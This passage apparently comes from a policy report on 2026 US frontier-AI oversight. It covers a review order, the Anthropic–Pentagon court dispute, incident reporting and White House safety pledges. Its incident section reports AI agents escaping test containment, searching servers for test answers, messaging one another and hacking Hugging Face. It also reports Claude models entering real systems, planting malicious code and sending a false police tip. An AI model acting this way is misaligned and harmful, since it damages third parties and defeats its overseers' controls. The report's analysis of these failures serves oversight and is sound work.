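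A separate provision gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with volunteers from the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators. Its staff find and confirm flaws, keep different teams from scanning for the same ones, and decide which repairs are most urgent. The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software, such as a banking system, not reports about what an AI model can do. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget.

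Finally, nobody may read the section on frontier models as authority to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

### One model, day by day

A hypothetical company has trained a model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to 20 banks, utilities and software makers on day 45 and to sell it to everyone on day 75. The names, findings and dates are invented, but the steps follow the order.

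- **Day 1.** The company asks whether Heron is covered, and government testers run the classified benchmarks. The order sets no deadline for an answer.
- **Day 12.** The NSA director, after consulting the other officials, designates Heron a covered frontier model.
- **Day 15.** The company gives the government access. The two sides have agreed who may use Heron, how they will protect it from thieves and dishonest insiders, and what they may disclose.
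- **Day 22.** Testers find that Heron can take over a type of controller that runs pumps at many waterworks. They tell the clearinghouse, whose staff confirm the flaw and contact the manufacturer.
- **Day 30.** The company and the officials settle the list of partners. The officials object to two of the company's customers and suggest a group of rural hospitals, which the order mentions as the kind of organisation that needs help.
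- **Day 45.** The partners receive Heron and use it to look for flaws in their own systems.
- **Day 75.** The company puts Heron on sale. The order requires no particular gap between the partners' access and the public's.

If everyone agrees, the manufacturer learns about its faulty controller 53 days before any customer could use Heron to attack it. But suppose the manufacturer needs 90 days to repair all the controllers. The officials want the company to postpone the sale, and the company refuses because a rival is about to launch a similar model. The order doesn't let the officials require a delay, and it has no provision for extending the 30 days. They would have to persuade the company or find some other legal power to stop the sale.

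The company could also have skipped day 1, and the officials might then have learned about Heron from the news. The Congressional Research Service lists this as one of three possible gaps, along with criteria that cover too few models and a review too short to find the dangers. It adds that taking part carries a risk, because federal systems holding details of several unreleased models would attract thieves and spies.

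### What happened in practice

Officials were examining new models before the framework was ready. Later in June, after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would limit its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (高雅, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that officials approved the early users one by one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July, after working closely with the government. On 21 July Google announced that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes both cases.

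On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use new frontier models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carries the story. One source said that companies would need explicit government approval for their choice of partners. The administration had launched its clearinghouse that week under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the deadline. A source said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving who got new models, although the order does not give the clearinghouse that role.

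A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that any testing was voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate if officials make requests and companies agree to them. OpenAI described its limits on GPT-5.6 this way, and that case is the better evidence because the company made its statement publicly. The claim that the White House will have to approve every future list of partners is much less certain.

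Having officials and the developer choose together who gets early access has an advantage over leaving the choice to the developer, since a company may favour its largest customers while the government may know which waterworks are most exposed. But early access to a powerful model is valuable, and officials could use their influence to include one company and leave out its competitor.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected to the whole direction of the policy. On the day of the CNBC story, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Sacks wrote that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". His point also affects the security case for the order, because a delay helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally good model, and anyone can get Moonshot's model weights.

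The framework does not fill that gap. 高雅 reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and that Trump's advisers told companies they would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. Chinese developers would presumably have ignored such a request anyway. The omission would be more serious if an American company published the weights of a model as capable as Heron, because nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

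The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with these companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The framework had to cover how secrets would be handled and how partners would be chosen. The order didn't require it to be classified, but the White House decided to share it only with companies in the process. An official told Axios that an unclassified document didn't have to be shared with everyone.

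The government produced the framework in two months, although the case for preparing early assumes that such arrangements take a long time to build. It could do so partly because its testers and the developers already knew each other. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the new process to mirror evaluations already under way. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the document is ready for use. Forlini reported after the August meeting that it was unclear whether the framework was really final, and 高雅 reported that no single official or department was in charge.

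Groups that seldom agree objected to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasons for any decision. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays their argument that large developers know the rules while everyone else has to guess. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings, although Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended on 4 August. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

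A small developer therefore can't tell whether a model it is training is likely to be covered, what it would have to hand over, or how long a review might delay its launch. It could ask the government, but it would have to ask before knowing the terms.

### Criteria that outsiders cannot check

Some of this secrecy is sensible, for the same reasons the Commerce Department's centre keeps details of its tests private. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to score just below the threshold, which would make the result worthless.

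But secret tests need checking, and the order doesn't provide for anyone outside the government to do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal from October, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In fact, the NSA shares the work of designing the benchmarks with the Treasury and CISA, but its director alone makes the final decision. A threshold set too low would delay harmless models for no reason, while one set too high would let a dangerous model be released without a review. Outsiders would have trouble noticing either mistake, at least until someone used the dangerous model in an attack.

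As a remedy, the Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the standards. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are independent organisations that work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud computing services that private assessors have examined.

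It also recommends that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A company that runs part of the electricity grid, for example, could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials chose a less suitable competitor.

Publishing the partner criteria would take little effort and reveal nothing about the tests, so there seems to be no good reason not to do it. The outside assessors are a more limited remedy. They could repeat a benchmark and find that the NSA had scored a model wrongly. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work, so they might be slow to accuse the NSA of acting for political reasons. The public also could not read most of their reports. The Federation admits that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers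 this manageable. For Heron's developer, the extra time would fall mainly between day 1 and day 12, where the order already sets no limit on the wait.

### When the government has other powers over a company

The order's clause against mandatory licensing gives developers limited protection against pressure to take part. It applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers.

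Export controls, which the Commerce Department used on Anthropic in June, are one such power. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for such controls. A company that asks on day 1 whether Heron is covered could therefore be giving the government a reason to restrict it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高雅 that the result was a system of "soft compliance", in which the programme is voluntary in name but a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

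The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented example of the government using other powers against a developer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

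Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" to the Pentagon, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One was a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Challenges under that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

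| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Paused one designation and Trump's government-wide ban |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Found the designation before it unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

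Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, thought the government was punishing a critic. In March she wrote that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She also found that officials had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, and had skipped a required step of considering milder measures (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In her August decision she observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

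The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems presented a national security risk that the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further appeal. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

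The two final rulings concern different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they leave the government a lawful way to exclude a developer from military work after a disagreement, even though a judge found that it had used another way unlawfully. By April the ban was already narrower in practice than it had originally been. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Anthropic could work for other agencies while the cases continued, and that defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

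The dispute was about a contract term that Anthropic had refused, not about safety testing. Nothing in the court record suggests that the government punished the company for withholding a model from testers. Anthropic had let government testers examine its models since 2024, but that did not protect it in this dispute, which was with another department. The case doesn't prove that a developer would suffer for declining a review under the June order, but it does give developers good reason to worry, especially those that sell to the government.

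The courts were also slow relative to a product launch. Anthropic got temporary relief against one designation within a month, but waited almost six months for a final ruling on it. A review under the order lasts at most 30 days, and a company pressured during that time would probably give in or postpone the release long before a final ruling.

The government arguably needs such powers. If testers found that Heron could shut down waterworks across the country and the company insisted on selling it, most people would want somebody to intervene, and the order itself provides no means of doing so. But developers don't know which findings would lead officials to act, or which power they would use. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and its restrictions on Anthropic, and called for clear rules in place of changing directives. 高雅 reports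 that Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, despite its experience with both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

The June order does not specify which test results justify a delay, how long a delay may last, or where a company can appeal, though Congress could do so in a law. The order's final section also rules out using it to enforce any right against the government. If officials kept Heron for 40 days or leaked its design, the company could sue only under another law or a separate contract.

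## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what existing channels did

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had let the American and British testing bodies examine their models for about two years. That month, both companies discovered that AI agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents offer evidence on whether this earlier contact helped governments learn of such break-ins early, or helped anyone stop them.

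### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know whose model was responsible.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped, searched other companies' servers for answers to their test, and broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. They took some private data and credentials, then attacked OpenAI's own networks. A security alert went off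 at OpenAI on 19 July. The next day, staff connected their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI announced its involvement.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after agents had overloaded an internal service and brought it down. The team later rebuilt the service, but the leaders of the response did not understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out.

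A government contact at OpenAI could not have reported the break-in while it was happening, because nobody there knew about it. But some staff had known for about six weeks that agents were getting onto the internet, and an official who heard about that in May might have asked whether it was safe to continue testing. Somebody at OpenAI would still have had to recognise the near miss as worth reporting, and the company's own security leaders did not.

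The testing agreements may not have covered the model that caused most of the damage. It was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, whereas the American agreements of 2024 were about models meant for release. The renegotiated terms may be broader.

A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which similar models were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. The institute had therefore measured the kind of ability behind the incident, but tests of the model could not show whether OpenAI's test environment would contain a model with that ability.

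### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July.

In each incident, a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems while attempting a hacking exercise. The most serious intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model put harmful software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. A third eventually identified its target as real and stopped.

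An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

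In August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts (records of what its models wrote and did) for the independent evaluator METR, staff found a batch that the July search had skipped. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

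METR's review exposed, almost by accident, an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed. But work with outsiders had also helped cause the problem, since all four incidents happened in environments that Irregular had built. Each additional tester, public or private, adds another place where a powerful model may run with its safeguards off.

The British institute's failure to contain agents in July involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that the model affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. OpenAI's models also misbehaved in the institute's tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet.

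The institute published its account on 4 August. Anthropic then studied the transcripts of the nine runs, and on 23 October it published its analysis alongside an independent one on the institute's website. The existing relationship hadn't prevented the incident, but it helped the company and the testers understand it afterwards, because both could examine the same evidence.

### The Philadelphia police tip

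On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, which it considered much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, running commands on someone else's server, and obtaining data behind a fee or an access check. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

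The best-documented case began with a routine exercise in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out sending forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

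The tip went to spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Police officials later met company representatives, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) carried the police statement on 9 October, before Anthropic published its report.

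The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. It was actually 81 days, or more than eleven weeks:

- 72 days passed between the tip and its discovery by Anthropic;
- 9 days passed between the discovery and the call to the police.

If Anthropic had phoned the police as soon as it found the tip, the police would have learned of it nine days earlier. To avoid the other 72 days of delay, the company would have had to check its agents' activity on live websites much sooner. The police could not have shortened the delay themselves, because nothing in the tip indicated that an AI had written it. If the tip had got past the spam filter, detectives might have searched for a witness who did not exist.

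*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a Claude model submitted one visa application on the State Department's public website in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. It learned of the applications from Anthropic on 8 October.

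Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

### Who heard, and when

All the dates in the table are from 2026. "Unknown" means that the public accounts above give no date.

| Incident | Event | Found | Affected party told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
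| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–12 July | By Hugging Face, shortly before 16 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | By 21 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, by Hugging Face; White House, unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude in three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | Notices sent 27 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Claude in a fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September |
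| Agents in the UK institute's tests | July | Unknown | Unknown | The institute ran the tests | 4 August |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | State Department, 8 October; White House, by 9 October | 9 October |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police, 7 October; White House, by 9 October | 9 October |

In the October cases, the police heard about the incidents two days before the public did, and the State Department one day before. Both heard as owners of the affected websites, much as any company would have. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the news came through the testing agreements.

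The July record is thinner. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on the Hugging Face incident. The official's statement does not establish whether OpenAI briefed him or whether the briefing came before the company's announcement. OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's report of 30 July both describe contact with the organisations their agents had harmed, but neither mentions telling a government. The companies may still have done so, since companies often leave private calls to officials out of public posts, and engineers may have called testers they knew.

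Congress, at least, seems to have known little beyond the public announcement. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing and express concern that the company had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. By then, OpenAI was working with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, on an outside assessment of the models' behavior.

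*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, observed that what policymakers learned depended on voluntary disclosure. It suggested questions for Congress to ask, such as whether OpenAI had noticed the breach before Hugging Face did. OpenAI had not, according to its August account, which dates its alert to three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. IAPS also wanted to know what rules OpenAI had for deciding when to tell its own leaders, the affected parties, law enforcement or the government, and whether it had followed them. The July announcement does not include this information. Such rules matter because a company without them might fail to use even a very good channel.

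### The White House makes reporting compulsory

Officials reacted to Anthropic's October disclosures within hours. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, said on 9 October that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Its leaders said in a statement to Axios, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and everyone affected.

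Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or penalize a company that stayed silent. It also left "incident" undefined and cited no law. It mentioned a memorandum that the leading developers had signed at the White House in September, but Trump had described that as only "morally binding". A company that ignored the requirement might therefore be breaking a promise, or defying the White House, without clearly breaking a law. After the export controls of June, few developers would want to risk the White House's response.

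For a short time, companies had an urgent duty to report incidents but no settled procedure for doing so, which is the difficulty that employees face in Wasil and colleagues' scenario. A few days after the requirement came, the task force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for agent incidents. Michael's role may make Anthropic uneasy, since the Pentagon had just won a court ruling that let it keep treating the company as a supply chain risk.

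The requirement to report incidents immediately could discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic found the October cases in its own records, contacted the agencies and published a report. The task force responded by describing the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Officials could hardly have ignored a false murder tip, but a rival company reading that statement might conclude that it is safer not to search old transcripts too carefully, and the requirement has no effect on incidents a company never finds. American aviation addresses this problem by waiving penalties for pilots who report their own honest mistakes. The October statement offered companies nothing similar.

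### What the incidents suggest about preparing early

People who want channels in place beforehand can point to the five days between 16 and 21 July. Hugging Face had told law enforcement and the public that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it. An official with a contact at each frontier developer could have asked all of them that afternoon whether the agent was theirs. OpenAI's agents were still active inside the company's networks and gained further access there on 19 July. Such a call might have prompted OpenAI to check sooner, although the news was already public and OpenAI does not seem to have made the connection until its own alarm went off.

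Hugging Face also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models, though this access would have been more useful a week earlier. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack.

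There is also a good case for the opposite view, that existing channels did little and only incidents produced action. Two years of testing agreements did not stop the intrusions or, as far as outsiders can tell, give governments much warning. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI made a public announcement, and in one day found incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The British institute restricted internet access after its own tests went wrong. The White House, which had relied on voluntary arrangements, demanded reports after Claude filled in government forms.

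But the agreements existed mainly to test what models can do, and an incident is often a failure of the company's own controls. The agreements' poor performance is therefore only weak evidence that a channel built for reporting incidents would fail. It is stronger evidence that we can't rely on engineers and officials who know each other from testing to pass on bad news without being required to.

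Faster reporting alone would also have changed little. In every case where the accounts give enough dates to compare, the developer took longer to find the incident than to tell the affected party. Anthropic took about three months to find the April intrusion and three days to send the notices. OpenAI took about eight days to find its incident and two to tell the affected party. A hotline can shorten only the delay in notification. The fourth Anthropic incident came to light because an outside evaluator was about to read the transcripts, so regular outside access to such records might help developers find incidents sooner. Developers would have to show outsiders much more of their internal work than they do when they hand over a finished model for testing.

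## Safety pledges made at the White House in 2023 and 2026

In 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, six companies signed a set of safety pledges at the White House. Companies had signed the first such set there just over three years earlier, in 2023, promising to share information about dangers with governments. The 2026 signatories mostly promised to monitor themselves more closely.

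### The promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

The companies committed to share information with governments and each other about trust and safety problems, dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards. A standing channel would carry much of the same information. But the White House did not say which office should receive it, how often, or how dangerous a capability had to be before a company reported it.

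The July promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so at first they covered no available product. In September the White House changed them to apply to models more powerful than the company's own best, which brought in companies behind the leaders.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum later in the same month as the first pledges. Of the sixteen companies, those four later signed testing agreements with the US government's centre. Some of the others, such as Adobe, don't train frontier models, but Meta does. Nobody can say whether the four would have signed the agreements without the pledges.

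### Checking the promises from public documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the commitments' wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They read blog posts, technical reports and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

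The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues concede that this promise didn't suit some signatories, which largely don't develop models.

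Four information-sharing indicators cover whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares with government, whether it has a forum for doing so, and whether the forum passes on information about risks. Public documents are poor evidence for most of this. A company that regularly warned officials in private would get no point if it had published nothing about the warnings, which it might not be free to disclose. A company that briefed officials yearly could get the same point as one that briefed them weekly.

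A good score on these indicators therefore shows that a company has publicly described a channel, but it is little evidence of whether the company reports bad news through it. OpenAI had the highest overall score for 2024, yet its July 2026 announcement of the Hugging Face intrusion did not mention telling a government.

Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments, since the White House collected public promises but set up no way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, stating what they did about each commitment and, in particular, whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. Without that disclosure, a company can get credit for promising what it already does.

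### What companies wrote into their own policies

After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks that explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. These frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, so they should give officials a better idea of what each company will do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. AI risk management is a young field, which may excuse some of the low scores, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to.

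Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, so an official could not predict from one what would make the company stop. Some companies have also weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries use such roles to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. The 2026 accord is largely meant to fill this gap.

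### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

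The accord takes up a single page, plus signatures. Most of its text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
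3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

None of the four layers sends anything to the government. Reports of danger go to the company's own board, so the accord commits the companies to less information sharing than they promised in 2023.

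The accord could still have made a difference inside OpenAI. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings had also gone to an independent board committee, someone with authority over the executives could have asked about them, although government testers would not have learned anything more.

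Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is hard, but government testers already do it regularly.

### Deadlines, and the task force that agreed them

The accord contained no dates. Trump assigned the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that later ordered companies to report incidents. When he announced the task force on 4 October, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, were to lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing the incident reporting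 system, is one of the vice chairs.

The task force also has to settle arguments within the government. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described the Cabinet as "fiercely divided" over AI. If the task force's members can agree, a developer that had been dealing separately with the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the White House might welcome one group that could speak for all of them.

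On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. It names Musk's SpaceX, where the September reports named xAI. The last column of the table is a judgement of how easily the public could notice a missed deadline.

| Deadline | What each company promised | Would outsiders notice a failure? |
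|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Probably, if companies name their auditors |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
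| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | Hardly, since the company need only try |

This is better than 2023, when the companies said they would start immediately but had no deadline for showing results. If a company hasn't announced a roadmap by New Year's Day, any journalist can point that out.

### What the auditors will check, and who will check them

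The deadlines cover when to hire an auditor, but not when the auditor must finish, what the auditor may see, or what happens if the audit goes badly.

A less obvious problem is that, under the accord's wording, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company's only control on its agents is that one employee reads a small sample of their activity records each month. If the employee does so, the control is operating as intended and the company passes, even if the agents broke into other people's servers that month.

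Minimum standards would help if they were demanding and applied to everyone. The ones due in January are internal, so each company can write its own. They are due a month after the company hires the auditor who will presumably apply them. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording in the frameworks, which is some reason to expect vague standards too. Vague standards would be a problem because an auditor can't find that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

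The accord doesn't define "independent" or create a body to approve auditors or review their work, and nobody has said who will check the auditors. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit, so an auditor known to be strict could lose business to a more lenient one.

An industry organisation might eventually do this. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let company leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. This resembles Demis Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers. Clayton knows that model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that supervises FINRA. But FINRA can also fine brokers and bar them from the industry. An AI body without such powers or government supervision would be closer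 to a trade association.

It is also unclear what the government will receive, because neither the September text nor the December deadlines entitle CAISSI or any other agency to an audit report, a summary, or even a warning that an auditor has found something alarming. The separate October demand for incident reports might not cover such a finding, since an auditor could discover a serious weakness before any model had exploited it.

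### Promises without a penalty

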